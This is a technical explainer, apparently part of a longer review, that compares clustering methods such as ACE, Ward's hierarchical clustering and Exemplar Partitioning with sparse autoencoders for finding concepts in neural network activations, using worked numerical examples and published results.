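*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of clustering to a modern network. Its method, ACE, finds concepts in an image classifier one class at a time. For "police van", it takes 50 photographs and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The small segments tend to show textures, and the large ones tend to show parts or whole objects. ACE enlarges every segment to the network's input size, passes it through the classifier Inception-V3 and records the activation at a late layer. It then uses k-means to group the activations into 25 clusters. The clusters have no hierarchy, so the different levels of detail come from the segmentation.

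ACE relies on an earlier finding that Euclidean distance in the late layers of image classifiers tracks how similar two images look to people. In a test of ACE's concepts, 30 participants saw sets of six images and tried to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts.

This is good evidence that the centres of the clusters are coherent, but not that whole clusters are, because ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centroid. Fifty photographs yield about 7,250 segments, so ACE discards at least 86% of them before anyone looks at the result. It also drops clusters whose segments come from only one or a few photographs. Participants agreed less on what the concepts were. On average, 56% described a concept with the most common word or a synonym of it.

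ACE sometimes returned what people would consider duplicates, such as three separate ocean concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether one should merge the concepts. K-means can't settle the question because it returns however many groups the researcher requests.

ACE ranks concepts by how often nudging an image's activation towards a concept raises the class score. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images inspected contained a jersey. Removing the five highest-ranked concepts from images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously got right. The network evidently relies on those parts of the image. But this is weaker evidence that the network uses the groups that k-means found, because the removal changed the pixels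 directly and the activations only indirectly.

### Merging BERT's activations into a tree

Hierarchical clustering, the method Elman used, produces groups at every level of detail. The usual version is agglomerative, merging two clusters at a time until it reaches the number the researcher wants. (The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) gives an example from vision, Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which apply it to a classifier's last hidden layer.) Ward's criterion selects the merger that increases the k-means error least. For clusters with n₁ and n₂ members and centroids c₁ and c₂, the increase is

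n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖c₁ − c₂‖²

On the six points above, merging A with B adds 2 to the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster means, and so does merging E with F. C then joins A and B, which adds 6, and D joins E and F, which adds another 6. These four mergers bring the sum to 16, the same value that k-means reached. The last merger would add 78, and a jump that large suggests that the data contain two groups.

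Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used this procedure on a 12-layer language model from Google. Ward's method compares every pair of points, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors. The team therefore reduced a sample of 5 million tokens from news articles to about 210,000 by removing function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They then clustered each layer's activations into 1,000 groups.

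Three annotators read 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. They also considered 187 possible merges between sibling clusters in the tree, and judged 142 of the merged groups (76%) still meaningful. In one such pair, one cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages and the other held decimals used for sums of money. Another cluster combined words for female relatives with job titles such as maid and housekeeper, even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex.

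Dalvi and colleagues set a fairly low bar for "meaningful", counting a cluster if its words shared any linguistic property, including a common ending or a hyphen. In 23% of the 1,000 clusters, at least 90% of the words had the same capitalization pattern. Such clusters are coherent but reveal little about what BERT has learned.

The team also tried assigning each token in new text to the cluster with the nearest centroid. The assignments were inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. They switched to a classifier trained on the clusters, and it reached 75% precision on held-out data. People could recognise the groups, but the centroids summarised them poorly, so other methods that keep only the centroids may have the same problem.

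*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reused the procedure to explain individual predictions, but its computational demands remained a problem. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, found that hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples, while k-means handled 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes. They also removed each concept's direction from the activations and measured the change in the model's confidence. On Llama-2-7B, the changes were 0.010 to 0.050 for k-means and 0.026 to 0.080 for hierarchical clustering, depending on the dataset. On RoBERTa and Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods performed about equally. A third method, which learns to transform the activations and then assigns each to its nearest representative, did best on Llama-2 and needed 2.5 GB.

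### Shared offsets and the choice of distance

Many researchers compare activations by cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. In language models, a high cosine similarity can be misleading. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that two random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 looks high but is below average.

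The cause is a large offset that all activations share. Suppose the mean activation is (10, 0), and we want to know whether a = (13, 3) or b = (9, 1) is the nearest neighbour of q = (11, 1).

| | Cosine with a | Cosine with b | Nearest to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.991 | 0.9998 | b |
| After subtracting the mean | 1 | 0 | a |

Centring, which means subtracting the mean, removes the shared 10 that hid how these activations differ. It turns q into (1, 1), a into (3, 3) and b into (−1, 1). So q and a differ from the average activation in the same way, and b differs from it in an unrelated way.

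Centring has no effect on Euclidean distance, because moving all points by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. In the example, b is closer to q by Euclidean distance both before and after centring. Centring matters when the researcher uses cosine similarity or normalises the activations (scales each one to length 1). For two vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same nearest neighbour.

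Normalising fits the view that a concept is a direction, since (1, 1) and (3, 3) could be the same concept at two strengths. But it discards the strength. It also magnifies small deviations from the mean, so (0.01, 0.01), which might be noise, becomes identical to (3, 3).

Centring can't fix every distortion. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosines to between one and five coordinates per model. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Subtracting the mean would remove the problem if these coordinates were constant, but some vary a lot from token to token, so they continue to determine which tokens count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most dominant coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained less than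 5% of the variation in the original ones.

Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation corrects for this, and it brought the similarities closer to human judgments of which words are alike. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosines weren't the ones that mattered most to the predictions. Distance in raw activation space can therefore be a poor guide to what the network uses, and so can clusters based on that distance.

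### Exemplar Partitioning

The memory required by hierarchical clustering and the need to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance both make it harder to map a whole language model. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) avoids both problems by processing activations in a stream and creating groups as needed.

Exemplar Partitioning (EP) uses a calibration sample to estimate the shared offset, which it subtracts from every activation before scaling the result to length 1. To set a distance threshold, it finds the p-th percentile of the cosine distances between pairs of activations within each batch, then averages these percentiles over the batches. The researcher chooses p. With p = 1, about 1% of pairs are closer than the threshold.

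The main step is leader clustering, a method from the 1970s. The first activation in the stream becomes an exemplar, the fixed representative of a region. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if it is within the threshold distance, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The exemplars therefore depend on the order of the stream. In practice, EP processes activations in batches, matching those it can to existing exemplars and running leader clustering on the rest.

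Rumbelow found that representing each region by the running mean of its members, as k-means does, often produced huge regions that absorbed most of the stream. This can happen because the mean drifts as points join. For example, if points arrive on a line at 0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.3 and 3.8, with a threshold of 2, the mean after two points is 0.75, so 2.5 is close enough to join. The mean then moves to 1.33, which is close enough for 3.3 to join, and after another update 3.8 joins too. All five points end up in one region, although the last is almost twice the threshold from the first. With a fixed exemplar at 0, the point at 2.5 starts a second region and the two later points join it.

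Rumbelow also objects to means because the average of several activations may be a vector the model never produces. An exemplar is a real activation from a known text, so it is easy to inspect and to look up in another model. EP also stores each region's mean for later use, and the means worked better than the exemplars in a test of concept detection. Fixed exemplars are therefore easier to justify for building regions than for describing them.

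EP stops when a full batch creates no new region. For the published dictionaries, a batch is 128 sequences of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations. Rumbelow didn't tune this rule and doesn't claim that later text would add no regions. If one in 16,384 activations on average still needed a new region, and these occurred independently, a batch would contain none about 37% of the time. The rule is reasonable for common kinds of activation but can easily end the search before rare ones appear.

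Once the dictionary is complete, EP assigns every activation to its nearest exemplar, even if that exemplar is farther away than the threshold. The number of regions depends heavily on p, the percentile used to set the threshold. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version, p = 1 gave only 5,796. Using a percentile makes thresholds comparable between layers, but it doesn't guarantee equally fine concepts. Rumbelow expects coarse regions to follow whichever concept contributes most to an activation, as they did in an experiment with prompts that named two colours.

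EP needs much less data than an SAE. The dictionary of 5,796 regions took 3.62 million activations. The comparable SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection, has about 16,000 latents and was trained on 4 billion activations, roughly 1,100 times as many. A dictionary closer to the SAE's size, with 18,674 regions, took 11.9 million activations, which reduces the ratio to about 335.

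Rumbelow cautions that token counts don't measure compute, because EP has to calculate distances to all its exemplars while the SAE trains an encoder and a decoder. A rough count suggests that EP also uses less compute. Comparing one activation of 2,304 numbers with 5,796 exemplars takes about 13 million multiplications. The SAE's encoder alone takes about 38 million, before decoding or training adjustments. This advantage matters only to the extent that the regions are as useful as the latents.

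### A cluster tree for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

In a 2026 experiment, researchers built a tree of clusters from the top down by running ordinary k-means on activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. They collected nearly 25 million activations from 50,000 documents in the Pile, a public collection of text. For the first level of the tree, they centred and normalised a random million of these activations and divided them into 64 clusters. They then used k-means to split every cluster in two, repeating this for five rounds to reach 2,048 clusters at the lowest level.

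Clustering from the top down avoids comparing all pairs of activations. A million activations form about 500 billion pairs, whereas one round of k-means with 64 centroids requires computing only 64 million distances. Afterwards, each of the 25 million activations was assigned to the nearest of the 2,048 lowest-level centroids. This skips the upper levels, so an activation can end up under a top-level cluster whose centroid isn't the nearest top-level centroid.

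Several of the 64 top-level clusters had recognisable themes, such as adjectives, verbs, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. One top-level cluster contained several lower clusters for the word "in", including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence. Dalvi and colleagues couldn't have found these different uses of "in" in BERT, because they had removed function words.

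The clusters for "in" show that proximity can capture both the word and its context. They also share a top-level cluster, which suggests that the word affects distance more than the context does, as in the example with vectors of length 3 and 1. But one person wrote the labels from the examples closest to each centroid, so, as with ACE, the labels describe the centres of the clusters better than the edges.

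Other splits made no sense. The verb cluster divided into two halves that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be", and elsewhere a cluster narrowed to a single word. Such splits are unsurprising, because k-means with k = 2 returns two groups whether or not the data contain two. Cutting a line of evenly spread points in the middle reduces the squared error by 75%, even though the line has no gap. Ward's method shows how much each merger increases the squared error, so a researcher can look for a jump like the one from 6 to 78. A tree that splits every cluster five times, by contrast, creates the same number of clusters wherever the natural divisions lie.

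## K-means as a sparse autoencoder with one active latent

K-means and SAEs both describe activations with a dictionary that all activations share and a separate code for each activation. The code lists how much of each dictionary element to add. The two methods differ in the codes they allow.

| Method | Non-zero entries in a code | Possible values of those entries |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Exactly 1 | Always 1 |
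| TopK SAE | At most k | Any positive number |
| K-SVD | At most k | Any positive or negative number |

The letter k refers to the size of the dictionary in k-means and the number of active latents in a TopK SAE. K-means with 16,000 centroids therefore corresponds to a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents and k = 1.

K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, is the classical generalisation of k-means and keeps the two alternating steps of Lloyd's algorithm. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for a good code for each data point. It then updates each dictionary element in turn by taking the points that use it, subtracting what the other elements contribute, and finding the direction and strengths that best fit the remainder. If every code has only one nonzero entry, fixed at 1, the other elements contribute nothing and the best fit is the mean of the points, which gives k-means. An SAE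 replaces the search with an encoder that computes the code in one step.

### The nearest centroid from a linear encoder

The squared distance from an activation x to a centroid c is

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(x · c) + ‖c‖²

The first term is the same for every centroid, so it can't affect which one is nearest. The nearest centroid is therefore the one that maximises

x · c − ½‖c‖²

K-means assigns an activation x to the centroid c with the largest value of c·x − ½‖c‖². This expression has the form of an SAE encoder, with c as the encoder direction and −½‖c‖² as the bias.

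For the six points in the previous section, k-means ended with centroids at (2, 2) and (8, 6), which have offsets of −4 and −50. Point C, at (4, 2), scores 12 − 4 = 8 for the first centroid and 44 − 50 = −6 for the second, so it goes to the first. Without the offsets, all six points would go to the second centroid because it is the longer vector.

A TopK SAE with k = 1 and these encoder settings would choose the right latent for C but give it a strength of 8, where k-means uses 1. If the decoder direction is the centroid, the reconstruction is (16, 16). Dividing every score by 1,000 and then adding 1 keeps the scores in the same order, so the SAE chooses the same latent, but with a strength of 1.008. The reconstruction becomes (2.016, 2.016). Dividing by a larger number would bring it closer to the centroid.

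A TopK SAE with one active latent can therefore approximate k-means arbitrarily closely, using the same number of dictionary elements. The best such SAE is at least as accurate as k-means on the same activations, although training may not find it. In one quick check on GPT-2, a trained TopK SAE needed four active latents (k = 4) to do about as well as k-means.

### From fixed points to rays

K-means gives every activation in a cluster the same reconstruction. If the SAE's one active latent can vary in strength, it can instead produce any point on a ray that starts at the SAE's fixed offset b and runs along the latent's decoder direction. The best reconstruction is the point on that ray closest to the activation.

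The table compares fixed centroids with rays drawn through the same centroids. Each point goes to whichever centroid or ray fits it better.

| Dictionary | Groups | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two centroids | A, B, C and D, E, F | 16 | 83% |
| Two rays from the mean, (5, 4) | A, B, C and D, E, F | 8 | 91% |
| Two rays from the origin, (0, 0) | A, B, E and C, D, F | 5.2 | 94% |

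Rays from the mean halve the error without changing the groups. Rays from the origin reduce it further, but they put A, at (1, 1), in the same group as E, at (7, 7), because both lie in the same direction. A researcher would therefore see different candidate concepts in the two dictionaries.

Whether A and E belong together depends on what length means in the network. If they are a weak and a strong case of one concept, it is correct to group them on one ray, and k-means has split the concept. If they are two unrelated kinds of input that happen to lie in the same direction, k-means is correct to separate them. The lower error doesn't show which is true, because a ray can fit both cases equally well.

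### Affine pieces and local principal components

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) extends the comparison to SAEs with several active latents. As long as the same latents are active, an SAE's reconstruction is an affine function of the activation x, meaning a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. Each set of active latents has its own matrix and vector, so the SAE divides activation space into regions, one for each set. K-means also divides the space into regions, but its reconstruction is constant within each.

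For TopK SAEs, they worked out the exact shape of these regions. Each latent has a centre, which is its encoder direction, and a weight that depends on its offset. The SAE activates the k latents for which the squared distance to the centre, minus the weight, is smallest. If k is 1 and all the weights are equal, each activation goes to its nearest centre, as in k-means. But the SAE reconstructs the activation from decoder directions, so a selected latent need not add a vector that resembles the activation.

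A second theorem identifies the autoencoder with the lowest loss among those that have a separate affine function in each region. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ per activation for each direction along which the region's reconstruction can vary. For any given partition, the best function reconstructs an activation as the region's mean plus the activation's deviation from that mean along the region's leading principal components, the directions in which the region's activations vary most. Keeping a component lowers the loss only if the variance along it exceeds λ.

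In the six-point example, the first k-means group varies mostly horizontally and the second mostly vertically. Each group has a variance of 2 along its first component and about 0.67 along its second. With λ = 1, the best function keeps one component per group, which reduces the error from 16 to 4. With λ above 2, it keeps no components and is equivalent to k-means.

From this, Budd and colleagues conclude that SAEs generalise k-means but are less accurate than clustering with local principal components. This conclusion depends on comparing the two methods over the same partition and ignoring dictionary size. A TopK SAE with 80 latents and k = 3 has up to 82,160 sets of active latents. Giving each set its own three principal components could take almost 250,000 directions, while the SAE uses 80.

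Sharing directions also lets one latent keep its meaning across many regions, whereas the first component of one region is unrelated to the first component of another. Budd and colleagues describe this as sacrificing accuracy for interpretability. That seems to describe the aim fairly, but the theorem is only about accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the shared directions match concepts.

They illustrated the theory with 100 points in a plane, arranged as a noisy horizontal line, a square and a noisy diagonal line. They compared k-means with three centroids, the same three clusters with one principal component each, and TopK SAEs with 80 latents and k = 1 or 3. The SAEs consistently had lower error than k-means but higher error than the clusters with principal components.

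This agrees with the general picture but supports the theorem only weakly. The SAEs had 80 dictionary elements while k-means had three, and they divided the plane differently, so the theorem doesn't predict which method should have lower error. An SAE with 80 latents could have had lower error than the local components. One component per cluster leaves the square's width unexplained, which gives an average squared error of about 0.016 over all 100 points if the points fill the square evenly. Eighty evenly spaced rays from the origin would pass within about 0.07 of every point, giving an average squared error below 0.006. The SAEs' higher error therefore probably reflects imperfect training.

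Lloyd's algorithm also has a counterpart in SAE training. With the assignments fixed, the best centroids are the group means. Similarly, linear least squares gives the best decoder for a fixed set of SAE codes. Budd and colleagues therefore alternated between adjusting the encoder in small steps and solving for the decoder exactly. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, this method gave ReLU SAEs much lower test error than ordinary training when data were scarce. For TopK SAEs, it became unstable at small k, the setting closest to k-means, and did worse than ordinary training at larger k.

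### K-means on Pythia-70M and GPT-2

The fact that SAEs reconstruct activations well is weaker evidence for superposition if clustering does about as well. An informal weekend experiment compared the two on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using k-means with about 4,000 and 16,000 centroids and published SAEs of the same sizes. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs but lower than the better ones, which often exceeded 90% with many more active latents.

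The first version of the experiment overstated the variance explained by k-means, reporting up to 90%, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. The code had two errors. It did not subtract the mean when computing the total variance, which made little difference, and it used a different definition of explained variance from the one used for the SAEs, which made a large difference. When a second researcher tried to reproduce the result, the explained variance was 60% with one formula and 72% with the other.

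The second researcher also ran k-means on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. K-means explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with k = 32. This gap of 8 percentage points is smaller than the 12-point difference caused by the choice of formula on Pythia, so such comparisons mean little unless both methods use the same formula.

The original experiment also used the k-means centroids as the directions of an SAE with one active latent. This did slightly better than plain k-means, as expected, because the latent's strength can vary from one activation to another. The small gain suggests that most of the remaining variation within these clusters was not along the centroid's direction.

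To check how well k-means does on data with no concepts in it, the experimenter then ran it on random data and tentatively found that it explained 70–85% of the variance. They had not checked the code and warned others not to trust the figure. For the simplest kind of random data, where each activation consists of 512 independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance, information theory limits 16,000 centroids to explaining about 4% of the variance in new data. The 70–85% figure is therefore plausible only if a few directions carried most of the variance in the random data, or if the code had an error.

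### A single direction with most of the variance

In real activations, one direction often carries most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values that many models produce at a few token positions, often the first. In the middle layers of the ten language models they examined, the first principal component accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

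A method can explain most of the variance in such data by reconstructing that one direction. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 activations are spread around a common mean at a typical distance of 10, and the other 10 all lie at one point 300 away from that mean. K-means with two centroids, one for each group, explains 90% of the variance but does not distinguish among the 990 ordinary activations.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with k = 64 and measured explained variance both overall and with the first principal component excluded.

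| Model | Variance along first component | Explained variance, overall | Explained variance, first component excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |

The Qwen SAEs have the best overall figure of the four, but they are the worst at reconstructing everything outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan did not test k-means, but the same arithmetic applies to any reconstruction method.

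How much this affects the informal figures depends on which tokens they included. If the Pythia activations included the massive ones, the first component alone could account for about 82% of the variance, and k-means, at 72–87%, would have captured little else. The GPT-2 check probably excluded the massive activations, rescaled the data or used a layer where they matter less, because an SAE that explained only 95% of the variance in activations like those in the table would not have fully reconstructed even the first component. Leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

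Massive activations also distort judgments about which latents matter. A TopK SAE with k of at least 2 can build the dominant direction from several latents whose perpendicular components cancel. For example, two latents that point 75 degrees to either side of that direction, each with a strength of 1.93, add up to one unit along it. Deleting both leaves a squared error of 1, but deleting only one leaves a squared error of 3.7, because the other's perpendicular component is no longer canceled. So each latent looks very important when a researcher deletes it alone.

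There are infinitely many such combinations, so different training runs find different ones. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one increased the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. With one active latent, the ambiguity disappears, because only a latent along the dominant direction can reconstruct it exactly. An L1 penalty also favours that latent, because the cancelling pair needs a total strength of 3.86 to produce the same result as that latent at strength 1. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

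### Why explained variance cannot separate sums from clusters

Even without massive activations, explained variance could not show whether a network stores sums of concepts or separate clusters. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is absent or present at strength 1. The activations are sums of these concepts, and an SAE with two latents explains all of their variance. But there are only four possible activations, so k-means with four centroids also explains all of it.

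Suppose the activations form four tight groups at unrelated positions. K-means with four centroids explains nearly all of the variance, and so does an SAE with one latent per group, since an SAE can reproduce k-means. Both methods therefore score close to 100% on both datasets. With many concepts, there would soon be more combinations than centroids, but a few common combinations could still account for much of the variance.

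When SAEs score higher than k-means, they also have much more freedom in how they describe each activation. Specifying one of the 3,072 centroids for GPT-2 takes about 12 bits. Specifying 32 latents from a dictionary of that size takes about 250 bits, and the SAE also sets a strength for each latent. This extra freedom should improve accuracy whatever the structure of the activations. In the Pythia experiment, k-means and the SAEs fell roughly on one line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, so k-means scored about as well as expected for an SAE with an L0 of 1. The experimenter concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs, which seems right.

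Explained variance can also miss differences that affect the network's predictions. Delisle and Tan retrained their SAEs on activations without the first principal component, then added that component back to the reconstructions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss 44% less than it had with the original SAEs.

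### SAEs used for clustering

Some researchers have used SAEs as clustering algorithms. One informal experiment clustered artificial points in a plane, arranged in 5 to 18 visible groups. Given only the two coordinates as input, an SAE with one active latent would separate the points by direction and merge groups that lie along the same ray. The experimenter therefore chose 100 reference points and replaced each point's coordinates with 100 numbers, one for each reference point, which were larger the closer the point lay to that reference. One direction in this 100-dimensional space can represent one location in the plane. Other SAEs build distances into the encoder itself.

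The SAE had one latent for each true group and trained for 500 passes over 1,000 points. A typical run recovered the groups almost perfectly on two of the four datasets. On a grid of 18 groups, it mixed up several of them, and on a dataset of "lollipops" it separated the round heads from the sticks in the wrong place. Assigning points by the decoder weights instead of the encoder, along with using more reference points and a wider measure of closeness, also gave good results on the grid.

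The experimenter also tried to find the number of groups by adding latents until the reconstruction error stopped falling. This worked for one dataset and failed for the other three. The experiment did not compare the SAE with ordinary clustering on the same 100 numbers, so the results may be mostly due to the conversion to distances. It shows that an SAE can recover groups under favourable conditions, but gives no reason to prefer one to k-means.

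In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to sort the reasoning steps of "thinking" models, language models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, far fewer than the dimensions of an activation (1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example). They kept k low because they assumed that a sentence involves one to three kinds of reasoning.

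They call this a form of subspace clustering, which assigns points to lines or planes instead of to centroids. The description fits because, with so few latents, the dictionary isn't overcomplete and each latent has to cover a broad category of sentences. Unlike k-means, the SAE can place one sentence in several categories. With three of 15 latents active, there are 455 possible combinations.

A language model named each category after reading 100 of the sentences that activated the category's latent most strongly and 100 random members. The random members help with the problem in ACE, where people saw only the centres of clusters. The team then scored each dictionary on how accurately and confidently a language model could sort sentences using the names, and on how distinct the categories were. Across nine models, the scores levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories, and the team chose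 dictionaries of 5 to 15. For one model with 7 billion parameters, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person. Retraining that dictionary with different random starting values reproduced 93% of its latents on average, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

Venhoff and colleagues then used the categories to steer a base model, meaning a model before its reasoning training. Wherever the base and thinking models disagreed about the next token, they found the SAE's most active latent in the thinking model and added a vector for that latent's category to the base model's activations. Keeping only the most active latent assigns each activation to a single cluster, as k-means does. On three sets of maths problems, steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and thinking models for four models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning,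 which rewards good answers, and about 11% for four that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning.

In two of the reinforcement-learning models, choosing the category at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The assignments therefore carried information that helped the base model continue correctly. This result supports the grouping more than the SAE's directions, because the team learned the steering vectors separately. They reasoned that the directions that explain variance may not be the ones that affect behaviour. None of their ablations replaced the SAE with k-means, which could also have assigned each token a category.

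## Inputs that carry several concepts at once

The main argument for SAEs over clustering is that they need far fewer latents than clustering needs clusters when inputs combine several concepts. Suppose each input has a colour, a shape and a language, each attribute can take ten values, and the three vary independently. An SAE can describe every input with 30 latents, one for each value, with three active at a time. Clustering needs a cluster for every combination, or 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 clusters. A fourth ten-value attribute would add ten latents to the SAE but multiply the number of clusters by ten.

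Using more clusters also requires more data. In a sample of 10,000 activations, each value occurs about 1,000 times but each combination only about ten times. An SAE that has learned "French", "blue" and "triangle" from other inputs can describe a French text about blue triangles even if its training data contained no such text, whereas clustering would have no centroid for that combination.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, makes a similar argument about networks themselves. A network could have one neuron for every pair of colour and shape, or one for each colour and one for each shape. A probe for "red" would work on both networks, although the first has no neuron for red. If a network stored every combination in an unrelated direction, an SAE would need 1,000 latents too, so the counting argument assumes that the network adds its concepts together.

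The argument that clustering needs a separate cluster for every combination of concepts assumes that all the combinations occur. Olah points out that n on/off concepts that combine freely have 2ⁿ combinations, while m on/off neurons have only 2ᵐ states. A network can therefore store more concepts than neurons, which is called superposition, only if most combinations are rare. Superposition is the usual reason for training SAEs, but it also implies that clustering has far fewer than 2ⁿ combinations to cover, though there could still be too many for any practical dictionary.

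### Two colours and two languages

A small example shows which concepts clustering finds when there are fewer clusters than combinations of concepts. In this example, the concepts red and blue have strength 3, French and English have strength 1, and the four concept directions are perpendicular. Each input has one colour and one language, and the four combinations are equally common. With the axes in the order red, blue, French, English, a red French input has the activation (3, 0, 1, 0).

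These are the same strengths as in the earlier example of words and contexts, so the squared distance is 18 between activations that differ only in colour and 2 between those that differ only in language. The table shows the best clustering of each size.

| Clusters | Groups | Mean squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 5 | 0% |
| 2 | Red; blue | 0.5 | 90% |
| 3 | Red French; red English; blue | 0.25 | 95% |
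| 4 | The four pairs | 0 | 100% |

Splitting the activations into two clusters by language instead would leave an error of 4.5. No row contains a cluster for French. With four clusters, someone who has labels can combine red French with blue French, but the distances give no reason to do so, since red French is much closer to red English than to blue French. Hierarchical clustering has the same problem, because it joins the activations by colour first.

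Rescaling the activations so that language had the larger strength would reverse the order, but colour would then appear only in combinations.

### Why an SAE may learn the pairs too

An SAE with four latents can represent this data with one latent each for red, blue, French and English, or with one for each pair of colour and language. The L1 penalty favours the pairs, just as it favoured a separate latent for French contracts. With decoder directions of length 1, separate latents for "red" and "French" need strengths of 3 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 4λ. A single latent that points along the whole activation needs a strength of √10, for a penalty of about 3.16λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the pairs have the lower loss.

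This differs from the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues found, where one concept implied another. Here colour and language are independent, but the penalty still favours combining them.

A small dictionary limits the problem, because 30 latents are too few for each of 1,000 combinations to have its own. But nobody knows how many concepts a real network has, and researchers usually train large dictionaries to avoid missing any. An SAE with 16,000 latents could give each combination its own latent, which would reduce its sparsity penalty. By the counting argument, a compact description exists, but training may not find it.

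TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. With k = 2, a TopK SAE can reconstruct the four activations perfectly with either dictionary, so its loss is the same for both. With k = 1, only the dictionary of pairs can reconstruct them perfectly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves a more general result for an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the two concepts ever occur together, mixing them in a latent lowers the reconstruction error.

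To see why, suppose one latent points along the first concept and the other along the second. When the first concept occurs alone, tilting the first latent slightly towards the second concept adds an error proportional to the square of the tilt. When both concepts occur, the same tilt reduces the error in proportion to its size, so a small enough tilt lowers the total error. If the concepts are equally strong and the second latent is held fixed, the best tilt is about 6 degrees when the concepts occur together a tenth as often as the first occurs alone, and about 32 degrees when the two cases are equally common.

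### Evidence for combined latents

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggested that latents that combine concepts could explain some of the results of Bricken and colleagues. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. With 16,384 latents, there was one for "the" in texts about complex analysis and another for "the" in texts about topology and abstract algebra. Bricken's team thought that the network might contain many such fine-grained concepts. Till argued that the network might instead have one concept for "the" and others for the topics, and that the SAE was combining them. Reading the latents' top examples can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same latents. Till also warned that latents for common combinations could take the place of latents for rarer concepts.

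Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on a network whose concepts they knew. Each input had one of two x concepts and one of two y concepts. The network stored them in a plane, with the two x concepts at opposite ends of one axis and the two y concepts at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to pairs of an x concept and a y concept. Changing the learning rate or the penalty's weight did not reliably prevent this.

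Commenters objected that the data couldn't identify the intended concepts, because someone could have generated the same points by treating the diagonals as the basic concepts. That seems right, and it also applies to the example with colours and languages. If every input has exactly one colour and one language, the four pairs are a legitimate description. Inputs that contain one concept without the other would be evidence for separate concepts.

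Anders and colleagues also tried this, using data in which 75% of inputs had a single concept. The SAEs found the single concepts more often, but still not reliably. The loss probably wasn't the cause this time. If all strengths are 1, single-concept latents have an average L1 penalty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 (times λ), while the diagonals have a penalty of 1.41 (times λ) on every input. Some of the SAEs must therefore have settled on a solution with a higher loss than the best one available. Till had noticed similar failures in the first version of the experiment and suspected that the tiny number of dimensions caused them.

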